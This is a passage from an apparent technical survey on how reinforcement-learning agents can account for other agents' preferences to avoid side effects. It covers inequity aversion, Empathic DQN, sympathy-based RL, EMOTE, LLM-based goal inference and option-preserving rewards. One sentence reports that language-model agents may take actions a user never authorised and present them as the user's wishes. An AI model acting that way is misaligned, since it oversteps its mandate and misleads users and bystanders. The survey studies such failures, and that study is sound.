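In inequity aversion, α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead, and each is divided by the number of other agents. Suppose an agent has a total reward of 4 and the two others have 10 and 1. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.4, the agent loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 for being behind the first and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for being ahead of the second.

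The estimates can influence learning in two ways. *Self-referenced reward* adds the social term to the agent's reward. *Self-referenced advantage* leaves the reward unchanged and alters how the agent updates its policy. The agent has a critic, a learned estimate of the value function, and it makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic predicted. The difference is the action's advantage. In the second method, the agent also calculates how much better or worse the outcome was for the other agents than its critic would have predicted, and adds the result to the advantage of its own action. For example, if an agent eats the last apples in a patch, the critic gives the other agents' positions a lower value, so the agent becomes less likely to do it again.

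Some versions of self-referenced reward also use a *look-ahead*, which adds the critic's value for the other agent's current position to that agent's running total. This is close to the swap in Empathic DQN, since it estimates the reward the agent itself could expect from that position.

### Three games

The researchers trained groups of agents in three games in which selfish behaviour leaves everyone worse off.

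In *Escape Room*, five agents have up to five steps to leave a room. The door opens if at least three of them pull a lever at the same time. Each of those agents loses 1 point, and each agent at the door then earns 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door.

In *Clean Up*, five agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills the river, and cleaning the river earns nothing.

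In *Commons Harvest*, seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples are nearby. Each agent can also fire a beam, which subtracts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the target's.

The table shows the group's total per episode and its poorest agent's total, averaged over eight training runs. The comparison agents use the others' true rewards. The benevolent self-referenced agents use the policy update, and the inequity-averse ones use the reward with the look-ahead.

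| Agents | Escape Room, group | Poorest | Clean Up, group | Poorest | Commons Harvest, group | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | −0.3 | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17 | −1 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, self-referenced | 15.7 | −1 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17 | −1 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, self-referenced | 17 | −1 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

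In Escape Room, agents that used their own rewards to judge outcomes for others did about as well as agents that saw the others' true rewards. An agent that has left through the door once has learned that doing so earns 10 points, so it can predict the benefit to another agent.

In each successful group in that game, the same three agents lost a point in every episode. The researchers added a ledger of each agent's estimated returns over many episodes, which reduced an agent's gains if it had been ahead. With inequity aversion, the poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.27, but the group's total fell to about 13 because the agents coordinated poorly. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled together in only 18% of episodes. Giving the agents a shared ledger of true returns made little difference.

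Self-reference had its best result in Clean Up. Benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most apples of the groups in the table, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. When inequity-averse agents judged others by their own rewards, the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning (an equal split would be 40%), and the poorest earned 252 points, more than twice as much as with true rewards.

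The self-referenced agents had less information than the agents that saw true rewards, so their better results probably come mostly from the look-ahead, which the others didn't have in this comparison. The look-ahead credits an agent that has just cleaned with the apples it can soon eat. Without it, an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of the cleaner. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents that saw true rewards stopped eating, so the researchers ended up with a weak penalty after tuning. The look-ahead roughly doubled the self-referenced group's production. Without it, that group would have produced about 700 apples, fewer than the 964 with true rewards. The Clean Up results therefore show that agents can do without each other's rewards, but not that their own guesses are better.

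The two methods also suit different preferences. Inequity aversion failed in Escape Room when it was applied through the policy update, where being ahead only shifts credit between agents and never lowers an agent's reward. The update method also weakens as groups grow, because it averages over all the other agents. With 12 agents in Escape Room, the benevolent version earned no reward.

### Why Commons Harvest is different

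In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents with true rewards produced 657 apples, while self-referenced agents produced 416. Part of the gap comes from poorer reward estimates. The reward model relied on image features that the policy had learned for another purpose, and the 50-point loss from the beam dominated what the model learned, making the 1-point reward for an apple easy to miss.

The additional apples didn't benefit the whole group, though. With true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, and the poorest ended with less than the poorest in a group of purely selfish agents. The self-referenced group divided its smaller harvest more evenly, but its poorest agent also earned less than the poorest selfish agent. A control agent that ignored the others and only rescaled its own reward left the poorest agent with 31 points, the best result for the poorest agent in this game, so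 an even division here doesn't show that an agent is concerned for others.

Inequity-averse agents with true rewards did worst because they shot at one another, although the damage varied enormously between runs. With seven agents, hitting one that is more than 50 points ahead reduces the attacker's penalty for being behind by 50α/6, or about 8.3α, at the next comparison. The attacker loses 1 point by shooting, so it gains overall if α is above roughly 0.12. The threshold is lower if the gap stays smaller for several steps. To avoid harm to others, a designer would have to leave out this penalty or keep it very small. Benevolence avoids this problem because it never rewards an agent for another's loss.

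### Seeing less, and wanting different things

In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. The researchers repeated two of the games with each agent's view limited to a 15-by-15 window around it. In Clean Up, benevolent agents that used the policy update still produced about 1,280 apples, while the inequity-averse group, which had been the fairest in the main experiments, produced none.

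The look-ahead caused the agents to produce no apples. Without it, the same agents produced 111, and adding it to agents that saw the true rewards cut their output from 573 to zero. The reward estimates weren't at fault, because their correlation with the true rewards stayed between 0.98 and 0.99. With the look-ahead, the critic had to value positions from a view of the map unlike those it was trained on, and the agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

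This matters for Empathic DQN, which relies entirely on valuing the other agent's position. Recognising that something good or bad has just happened to somebody is easier than predicting how well things will go for them. But avoiding side effects often requires the prediction, because the harm can come later. When the robot leaves the fridge open, for example, nothing bad has happened to the next cook yet.

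Another test in Clean Up gave two of the five agents 2 points per apple instead of 1. A self-referenced agent values everyone's apples as it values its own, so its estimates don't reflect this difference. The poorest agent still scored higher with self-referenced rewards than with true rewards: 101 points versus 1 with benevolence, 224 versus 117 with inequity aversion, and 121 versus 16 with social value orientation.

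The test is mild because apples were good for every agent and only the amount differed. Even the agents that saw the true values didn't act on them. In every group, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest and ended with about twice the return. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* acknowledges that the test therefore doesn't show whether judging others by one's own values would mislead an agent that would otherwise respond to the difference.

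All three games measure cooperation, which is related to avoiding negative side effects but isn't the same. An agent that refuses to pull the lever fails to help, but it leaves nobody worse off than if it weren't there. Eating the last apples in a patch is closer to a side effect, because the agent takes food from others as a by-product of getting its own. Every agent in a group was also a learner with the same social term, so the others could repay its restraint. A household robot has to be considerate towards people who aren't training alongside it, and none of the games tests that.

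### When the other is not like the agent

In the Peanut scenario, a robot that judged the kitchen by its own rewards would be indifferent to the cook's allergy. Raising the caring coefficient wouldn't help, because it multiplies an estimated loss of zero.

When another agent's goals differ from the robot's, judging that agent by the robot's own rewards can do more harm than ignoring it. Bussmann and colleagues mention that a robot, unlike a cat, may receive a reward for plugging itself into a wall. Suppose the robot values being at the socket at 10 points and loses one point for each of the four steps it takes to carry the cat there. If it judges the cat by its own rewards, it will carry the cat to the socket once its caring coefficient is above 0.4. If the cat loses 5 points each time somebody picks it up, a robot that cares this much is worse for the cat than a selfish one. An impact penalty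 would give the robot no reason to move the cat.

Bussmann and colleagues suggest a more cautious version based on the silver rule of not doing to others what you would not want done to yourself. The robot would then project only its negative rewards onto others. This would leave the cat in peace, but it wouldn't protect the cook with the allergy. It could also create an interference incentive. If water ruins the robot's circuits, the robot may keep the dog out of the pond.

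Opposed goals are even harder to handle. *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal et al., 2022) identifies the assumption of shared goals as a key limitation of Empathic DQN and reports experiments on a version of Pacman. Pacman earns points for eating pellets, and a ghost tries to kill it. A ghost one square away from Pacman is close to getting what it wants. But if Pacman imagines swapping places with it, Pacman sees a ghost one square away, which is about the worst position it knows. Pacman would wrongly conclude that the ghost is better off at a distance, as Pacman itself is.

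The method no longer happens to work once Pacman eats a power pellet, which lets it harm the ghost and earn 50 points for doing so. If the swap exchanges only their positions, Pacman still imagines itself with the power to attack a nearby ghost, so it rates the ghost's situation as excellent when the ghost is in danger.

An agent's rewards concerning physical damage are the most likely to apply to other agents. A robot that has learned to avoid falling from a height can apply that lesson to nearly anything with a body, whereas two people may disagree about whether a dish is delicious or disgusting. Rewards tied to a particular task carry over least well, so Bussmann and colleagues suggest keeping them separate from rewards related to physical harm instead of adding both into one number.

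A robot can recognise even bodily harm to others from its own rewards only if it can suffer that harm, has suffered it or something like it, and loses reward as a result. Collisions meet these conditions for most robots, but smoke, spoiled food and a cold house do not, because they harm people without affecting the robot. For an unfamiliar kind of agent, Bussmann and colleagues propose using the robot's own rewards as a first guess and combining them with what the agent's behaviour reveals about its goals. They also suggest letting the other agent signal when something has hurt it badly. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues later developed a method that requires the other agent's values only to be analogous to the robot's own, not the same.

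## Inferring others' goals from their behaviour

A robot that assumes a cat shares its rewards may keep carrying the cat to a wall socket. If it watched the cat, it would see that the cat never goes there on its own. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates another agent's reward function from such evidence by searching for rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. This estimate could replace the reward and value functions that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave their robots in advance.

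### One habit, four reward functions

Many different goals can usually explain the same behaviour. *EMOTE* (Senadeera et al.) gives the example of an agent that walks from point A to point B. The agent may be drawn to B, but it could equally be repelled by A.

This matters when a robot has to predict harm. Suppose a roommate comes home every evening, goes from the hallway to the kitchen and stays there. Each reward function below makes that behaviour optimal. The last column shows how much the roommate loses, with a discount factor of 0.9, if the robot takes away the kitchen key but leaves the living room open.

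| Roommate's attitude | Hallway, per step | Kitchen, per step | Living room, per step | Loss without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Dislikes the hallway | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes the kitchen a hundred times as much | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot would learn more on an evening when somebody else had locked the kitchen. If a roommate then stayed in the hallway, the robot could rule out that they disliked the hallway. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which experiments like this can identify a goal in principle. The observer must see everything and be free to design new environments, and the agent must maximise its utility and carry its goal over perfectly to each of them. A household robot that locked doors to find out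 what people want would cause the harm it is supposed to avoid. No choice between rooms would distinguish the first row from the third, since the two differ only in scale.

### The sympathy framework

In 2022, Senadeera and colleagues built a robot that infers another agent's rewards while it learns its own task. The two agents take turns. The robot sees what the other agent does but not the rewards it receives, and the other agent follows a fixed policy. To narrow the search, the method assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same few yes-or-no features, such as "ate a pellet" or "opened the door". The robot then only has to find the other agent's weights, which it does as follows:

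1. A neural network learns to predict the other agent's actions. It gives each action a score $\hat Q(s,a)$ and converts the scores into probabilities, with higher scores making an action more likely:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\hat Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\hat Q(s,a')}}$$

2. The method treats these scores as the other agent's Q-values. By the Bellman equation, an optimal Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted best Q-value at the agent's next turn. Rearranging the equation gives the reward:

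$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

The robot fits the feature weights to these rewards.

3. The robot multiplies the inferred weights by a constant, so that their absolute values add up to the same total as its own.

4. It trains on a mixture of the two rewards, $\beta R + (1-\beta)\hat R$, where β is its selfishness, as in Empathic DQN.

The first two steps don't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the network scores the roommate's options in the hallway as 2 for going to the kitchen and 0 for staying, and so predicts an 88% chance of going. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same 88%, because only the difference affects the prediction. If the best score in the kitchen is 5 and γ is 0.9, the inferred reward for going is 2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 with the first pair and 12 − 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 with the second. The robot can't tell from the observed behaviour which sign is right. Fitting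 the feature weights averages over many such rewards, but it can't correct the scores, which the robot has already fixed.

The third step is another convention for comparing people, and it assumes that both agents care the same amount in total. Because that total is fixed, if the method wrongly puts a large weight on one feature, its weights on all the others will be too small.

The selfishness β changes from move to move. Let $\hat V$ be the other agent's best prospects in a state according to $\hat Q$, and *V* the robot's own prospects if it considered only itself. Then

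$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\rho}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\hat V(s') - V(s')}{\max_{s''}\left|\hat V(s'') - V(s'')\right|}$$

Here *s′* is the state right after the robot's move, and *s″* ranges over the states that its available actions could have produced. A separate network predicts these states. If the move leaves the other agent much better off than the robot, ρ is close to 1 and the robot gives more weight to its own reward. If the other agent is much worse off, ρ is close to −1 and the robot gives more weight to the other agent's reward. Senadeera and colleagues wanted to keep the robot from being so sympathetic that it lets a predator eat it.

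The constant *c* sets how strongly the robot reacts to inequality. At *c* = 0, both rewards always count equally, while a very large *c* makes the robot swing between complete selfishness and complete altruism over tiny differences. The caring coefficient used with fixed weights corresponds here to (1 − β)/β, which simplifies to $e^{-c\rho}$. At *c* = 1, this coefficient should therefore range from about 0.37 to 2.7, and β from 0.27 to 0.73.

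### Pacman and the ghost

The first tests used three Pacman mazes of different sizes. The ghost chases Pacman 80% of the time and otherwise moves at random. Pacman gains 10 points for a pellet, 100 for clearing the maze and 50 for harming the ghost after eating a power pellet. It loses 500 if the ghost kills it and 1 for each step on which nothing else happens.

In the smallest maze with *c* = 1, β averaged 0.27 for moves that harmed the ghost, so the ghost's inferred reward counted about 2.7 times as much as Pacman's own. For moves that got Pacman killed, β averaged 0.86, which corresponds to a caring coefficient of about 0.16.

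The first figure is the lowest the formula allows, but the second is above the supposed maximum of 0.73. Senadeera and colleagues note that ρ stays between −1 and 1 only if the robot predicts the possible next states well. An average of 0.86 means that on some of the fatal moves the actual outcome was more unequal than any outcome the network had predicted. This error made Pacman protect itself more than intended, but an error in the opposite direction would make it protect the ghost too much and itself too little.

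Sympathetic Pacman won often in all three mazes and harmed the ghost less than selfish Pacman did. Surprisingly, it also won more games and earned more reward. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that its policy was easier to learn, since it could always avoid the ghost instead of switching between fleeing and hunting. Selfish Pacman had evidently not found its best policy, because that policy would have earned at least as much of its own reward as sympathetic Pacman did.

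They also trained agents with β fixed at various values. Some of these agents won often and rarely harmed the ghost, while others did only one of these or neither. A designer would have trouble knowing the right value in advance. The designer still has to choose *c*, but in Pacman its value made little difference as long as it was above 0.

The inferred rewards probably explain much of Pacman's restraint. In the smallest maze, the ghost's inferred weight for being harmed was −290. Pacman's immediate reward for harming the ghost is therefore 50β − 290(1 − β), which is negative for any fixed β below about 0.85. Most fixed values of β should have discouraged the attack itself, so the benefit of a changing β must come from the rest of the game.

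The same inference gave the ghost a weight of −257 for an ordinary step, nearly as negative as its weight for being attacked. Nobody can measure how wrong this is, because the ghost follows a hand-written chasing rule and has no reward function to compare it with. But ordinary steps happen all the time, and sympathetic Pacman shares in the supposed penalty for each one.

### A door worth 10.8 or −2.3

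The errors are easier to see in the second set of tests, because the other agent's goal is obvious. The robot and the other agent each collect pellets of their own colour, and only the robot can open a door between them. The robot loses 1 point for opening it and gains nothing. In the first layout, the door shuts the other agent off from all its pellets. In the second, the other agent can move around freely but one of its pellets is behind the door.

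| Inferred weight for the other agent | First layout | Second layout |
|---|---|---|
| Door | 10.8 | −2.3 |
| Other agent eats its own pellet | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Robot eats its own pellet | −1.7 | −3.3 |

The other agent wants pellets in both layouts, and the door is only a way to reach them. In the first layout, its prospects improve as soon as the door opens, so the method attributes the benefit to the door. In the second, the other agent may be far away when the door opens and reaches the pellet much later, so the method attributes more of the benefit to the pellet. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the difference to this delay. However, they counted only the moment of opening for the door feature in the first layout, but every moment the door stood open in the second, so the two weights are hard to compare directly.

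Confusing a means with an end does little harm in the room where the robot made the mistake, because opening the door does help there. It can do more harm when the robot applies the weights elsewhere. Under the weights from the first layout, an open door is worth nine pellets, so the robot would open a door to an empty cupboard even if that meant destroying eight of the other agent's pellets. Under the weights from the second layout, it would have a reason to keep doors shut.

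In the first layout, the sympathetic robot collected its own pellets and also opened the door, which a selfish robot had no incentive to open. At *c* = 1, its β for opening the door was 0.29, so opening it was worth 0.29 × (−1) + 0.71 × 10.8, or about 7.4 points. In the second layout, β was 0.57 and the same calculation gives −1.6. The robot's only incentive to open the door was therefore the pellet behind it, which was worth about 2.2 points to the robot once the other agent ate it. The robot won about as often as in the first layout and opened the door a little less.

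With some fixed weights, the robot opened the door more often but won less often. Raising *c* had the same effect. The inferred preferences partly explain this in the second layout, where the other agent seemed to mind the robot eating its own pellets, so giving that agent more weight left the robot with less reason to finish its task.

With an impact penalty, the robot would have left the door shut in both layouts. This would not strictly be a negative side effect, because the door was closed before the robot arrived. Unlike Pacman, which tests whether a robot will avoid doing harm, the door games test whether it will help.

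### EMOTE

*EMOTE*, which Senadeera and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the rearranged Bellman equation but obtains the other agent's Q-values differently. The idea resembles understanding somebody's love of liquorice by imagining that they are eating chocolate. In place of a separate Q-function for the other agent, the robot learns to translate the other agent's situation into one that it understands from its own experience:

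1. The robot learns its own Q-function from its own rewards.
2. An *imagination network* takes the scene as the other agent sees it and redraws it.
3. The robot feeds the redrawn scene into a copy of its own Q-function. Training changes the imagination network until the robot's preferred action there matches what the other agent actually did.
4. The robot uses its Q-values for the redrawn scene as the other agent's Q-values for the original scene, and calculates the rewards from them.

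In Senadeera and colleagues' 2023 preprint, one agent seeks green pellets and another seeks red ones. The second agent steps left towards a red pellet, where the first would have gone down towards a green one. If an imagination network swaps the colours, the first agent would also step left, so that agent can value the red pellet as it values its own green one.

The network could match the other agent's actions with wildly altered scenes, so its training also penalises changes. With $s_i$ for the original scene and $s_e$ for the redrawn one, it minimises

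$$(1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CE} + \delta\,\lVert s_i - s_e\rVert_1$$

CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives a low probability to the action that the other agent took. The second term adds up the changes to the scene, and δ sets the balance between the two terms. When δ is close to 1, the network hardly changes the scene and the robot attributes its own rewards to the other agent, as Empathic DQN does. High values of δ worked best because they kept walls and floors recognisable.

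Using the robot's own Q-function produces inferred rewards of about the same size as the robot's, so they don't need rescaling. It also removes the freedom to add a constant to every score in a state, because the robot's actual rewards determine its scores. Senadeera and colleagues say the method therefore infers a unique reward function, provided the agents are analogous, meaning that for everything one agent values, the other values something to a similar degree.

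A unique answer may still be wrong. If the roommate leaves the hallway for the kitchen, the network could redraw the kitchen as something the robot likes or the hallway as something the robot avoids, and either would match the walk. The penalty on changes would favour the smaller alteration, but the size of an alteration is not evidence of what the roommate prefers. The method rules out the possibility that the roommate likes the kitchen a hundred times as much only because it assumes that nobody's preferences are so much stronger than the robot's.

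### Results against the earlier framework

Senadeera and colleagues put EMOTE into their 2022 framework and compared the two in four games. In the assistive games, the robot opens a door by stepping on a button in front of it. In the adversarial games, the other agent can harm the robot until the robot steps on a button that temporarily reverses their roles. EMOTE has two versions, one that redraws the scene square by square and one that redraws it as a whole image. The benchmark is a hand-written translation that swaps the pellet colours and hides the button.

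| Game and measure | Selfish | 2022 framework | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 1: won | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Assistive 2: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Assistive 2: won | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1: harmed the other | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
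| Adversarial 1: won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial 2: harmed the other | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial 2: won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

EMOTE's clearest gain was in the first adversarial game, where it roughly halved the harm while the older framework barely reduced it. The older framework failed to infer that the other agent minds being harmed. It also inferred that the agent strongly dislikes taking steps and pressing the button, which Senadeera and colleagues attribute to the rescaling. In the second adversarial game, all the considerate robots harmed the other agent less than the selfish robot did, but they also won far fewer games. Most of the rates below 0.9 have margins of 0.1 or more either way, so a difference as small as 0.10 versus 0.12 is not meaningful.

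In the second assistive game, the robot opened the door about twice as often with EMOTE as with the hand-written translation, even though the translation correctly represented what the other agent wants. EMOTE may have done better partly because of a mistake. Its imagination network sometimes redrew the button as one of the robot's own pellets, because the other agent walks towards the door behind the button much as the robot walks towards food. This gave the robot a reason to press the button, but it shows that EMOTE can confuse means with ends too.

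In the adversarial games, each agent flees when the other can attack, so the robot also had to recognise who could harm whom. When Pacman imagines swapping positions with the ghost, it may wrongly keep its own power to attack. EMOTE learned to swap this power too. In the first adversarial game, it changed the button's value from 0 (inactive) to an average of 0.76, and from 1 (active) to an average of 0.24.

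A third kind of game comes closest to the salad robot's situation. The robot collects its own pellets and can trample those of two other agents. On average, a selfish robot used up 2.38 of one agent's pellets and 1.66 of the other's. EMOTE's image version reduced these to 1.75 and 1.08, the same as the hand-written translation, and won 93% of games, compared with 95% for the selfish robot. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, did nearly as well, at 1.90 and 1.26 with 94% of games won. The differences between the two methods' pellet counts are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 0.3, so this game gives little reason to prefer EMOTE to the older method.

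EMOTE would be difficult to scale up. According to the preprint, each modelled agent needs a new imagination network, so a robot in a house with six residents would have to train six, and it would have none for a guest. The robot also needs the scene as the other agent perceives it, which robots that share their sensors can provide but people can't. Senadeera and colleagues add that EMOTE will be uninformative if the other agent's goals are much more complex than the robot's, or have no counterpart among them. An agent that collects things, for example, has no obvious way to understand one that explores. This is likely to be a problem with people, whose goals are much more varied than those of a robot that makes salads.

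An impact penalty would protect the guest's plate as well as a resident's, although it can't tell which plate the guest would miss.

### Language models as a source of preferences

All of these robots start without any idea of what agents tend to want. A language model has learned from a great deal of text by and about people, so it can guess that somebody going to the kitchen is hungry and that a door is a way to reach what lies behind it. Several recent methods use such guesses for *inverse planning*, which considers a list of possible goals and asks how likely the observed actions would be under each one:

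$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \propto P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Suppose a robot thinks its roommate is equally likely to want to cook or to clean. The roommate opens the fridge, which a cook would do with probability 0.6 and a cleaner with probability 0.3, so cooking is now twice as likely as cleaning. The roommate then picks up a cloth, which a cook would do with probability 0.05 and a cleaner with probability 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities of the two actions gives 0.03 for cooking and 0.15 for cleaning, so cleaning is now five times as likely as cooking.

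*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds something with a person who sees the construction from another side and has a private target. A language model generates plausible actions for each possible target and compares these with what the person has done. The resulting probabilities go to the robot's planner and to the component that talks to the person.

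Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method could use such probabilities directly, with one value function for each possible goal. But if the true goal isn't among those considered, observing more behaviour won't add it.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports a test of goal inference in 300 scenarios where a person looks for objects in an apartment. A language model combined with inverse planning was more accurate overall than other text-based models, especially when the person had updated a belief.

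How accurately an observer can infer an agent's goal depends heavily on how much of the agent's behaviour it has seen. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested models that predict an agent's goal from its path, though it did not show that a language model would perform the same way. The best model ranked the correct goal first in 14% of cases after a tenth of the path, 36% after half and only 56% at the end. Results were similar for agents that were absent from its training. A robot often has to make decisions, such as whether to take a key, early in the path, when these predictions are least accurate.

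Language models can also write the reward function itself. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a model propose reward functions as code, then improved them by evolutionary search until they fitted an expert's behaviour. They report accurate rewards in simulated movement, gridworld and phone-operating tasks. A person can read such code, so a line that gives 10.8 points for an open door would be easy to notice and question. However, Sapora and colleagues inferred the goals of experts whose tasks an agent was meant to learn, not what a bystander would mind.

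A model may name a goal correctly but not use it well. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) warns that models may answer questions about people's beliefs by matching the questions to similar training examples. According to *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier test, SimpleToM, suggested that models may grasp what somebody believes but often fail to predict what that person will do, or to judge whether the action is appropriate. A robot that tries to avoid side effects has to predict what people will do as well as infer what they believe. For example, it has to work out that a cook who believes the fridge is shut won't come to check the milk.

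Models also have trouble recognising discomfort, a reaction that matters a lot for side effects. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), robots run by language models filled in questionnaires about their encounters with people. Their ratings of people's engagement were valid, but their ratings of comfort and strangeness failed systematically. The failure appeared in five models and again in live trials, although those had only two participants. A robot with this weakness could fail to notice that it is making someone uneasy, even when it correctly judges that the person is engaged.

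### Simulating what people would agree to

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, tested more directly whether thinking about absent people changes an agent's decisions. They start from contractualism, the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all accept. Bargaining with everybody is usually impractical, so a model can simulate the bargain. One of the formulas they suggest for the ideal result is the *Nash product*, which multiplies the utility gains of everyone affected:

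$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x)$$

Each person's gain is measured against having no agreement. The product avoids one difficulty with sums, because its ranking of the options doesn't change when one person's utilities are multiplied by a positive number. It also favours options that benefit everybody. If Ana gains 12 and Ben gains nothing, the product is 0, whereas gains of 6 and 2.5 give 15. However, the product makes sense only if nobody loses, since two losses would multiply to a positive number.

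The experiment used prompts instead of this formula. Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a common rule, such as not opening another person's protected files. In one case, the file belongs to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the 120 easy cases, the benefit is small and goes only to the rule-breaker.

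Prompts that told four models to follow rules worked well in the easy cases and badly in the hard ones. Prompts that told them to simulate a negotiation between the affected people gave nearly perfect results in both, but produced the longest answers. A combined prompt let the model choose between the two methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. This saved effort in the easy cases and kept much of the accuracy in the hard ones. The combined prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

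The rule-following prompt fails for much the same reason as an impact penalty. Both protect the collaborator's file whether or not the collaborator would object to a change. But Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, without consulting any collaborator, using a standard that one can apply by simulating a bargain. A near-perfect score therefore shows that the models can reproduce the researchers' view of what people would accept.

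Simulated people may not represent the views of real ones. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) reviews studies in which models playing political roles drifted from those roles towards their own default positions. Groups of simulated debaters also converged more strongly than human groups did. A simulated Ana and a simulated Ben may therefore agree only because the same model played both.

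Models can also treat people's preferences as settling a question when they don't. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models systematically fail to distinguish cases where stated preferences determine an action from cases where they don't. An agent built on such a model may do something its user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted. The risk is probably greater for bystanders, because they have usually stated no preferences and may never see what the agent claims on their behalf.

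## Protecting what others can do and know when their goals are unknown

A robot doesn't have to guess what a guest wants if it leaves them able to do whatever they might want. It still needs a model of what the guest can do, such as which doors they can open and which shelves they can reach, but that model doesn't require knowing the guest's goals.

### Keeping skills available

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe abilities as *options*. An option is a skill with a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for stopping. For example, "fetch a parcel" might start in any state where the key hangs somewhere the person can reach. Only the set of starting states, written $\mathcal{I}$, affects the acting agent's reward. On the step that finishes its task in state $s'$, the acting agent receives

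$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{\mathcal{I}} P(\mathcal{I})\,\mathbb{1}[s' \in \mathcal{I}]$$

Here $P(\mathcal{I})$ is the probability that the next skill anyone attempts has the starting states $\mathcal{I}$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the skill can start in $s'$ and 0 if it can't. The sum is therefore the probability that the next person can start the skill they attempt. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call $\alpha_2$ a budget. If the acting agent loses a point per step, $\alpha_2$ is the largest number of extra steps it will take to raise the sum from 0 to 1.

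In one example, a building has a locked mail room with a single key. The acting agent has to take the key, collect a package and hang the key in Room 1, Room 2 or the Common Area. Five other agents, A to E, may want a package later, and the acting agent considers each equally likely to be next. Only C and D can enter Room 1, everyone except E can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the Common Area.

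| Where the key hangs | Others who can reach it | Bonus at weight 1 | At weight 5 | At weight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Room 2 | 80% | 0.8 | 4 | 20 |
| Common Area | 100% | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Without discounting, leaving the key in Room 2 rather than Room 1 justifies up to 0.4 extra steps at weight 1, 2 at weight 5 and 10 at weight 25. Leaving it in the Common Area rather than Room 2 justifies up to a further 0.2, 1 and 5 steps. In the experiment, the acting agent left the key in Room 1 at weight 1, in Room 2 at weight 5 and in the Common Area at weight 25. The published account doesn't give the distances, but these choices imply that Room 2 takes one or two more steps than Room 1, and the Common Area one to five more than Room 2.

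The last improvement helps only E, so it is worth half as much as the one before it. A designer who picks a weight of 5 has accepted, probably without noticing, that E may get no mail.

The bonus is never negative if $\alpha_2$ is positive, so it gives the acting agent no reason to delay finishing, whereas a reward that includes the other agents' negative returns can. The bonus also covers the case of a robot that leaves with the only key, which attainable utility preservation largely misses. But the bonus ignores effort, so a skill that can be started counts in full even if it now takes a hundred steps.

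Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest correcting this by multiplying each available skill by its value $V(s')$, which works only if the values are positive. The cook whose dinner has a value of −3.44 would add −3.44 to the sum when able to cook and 0 when locked out. The robot would therefore do better by locking the kitchen.

### Side effects in symbolic planning

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen and colleagues, uses symbolic planning to protect other agents' abilities. The planner starts with a full description of the world and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A state is a list of true facts, called fluents, and each action requires certain facts, adds some and deletes others. In this setting, nothing changes unless an agent acts, so comparing outcomes with the initial state doesn't create an interference incentive.

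They define three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is any changed fact that the goal didn't ask for.
- A *goal side effect* is a goal that another agent could have reached before the plan and can't reach afterwards by any sequence of its own actions.
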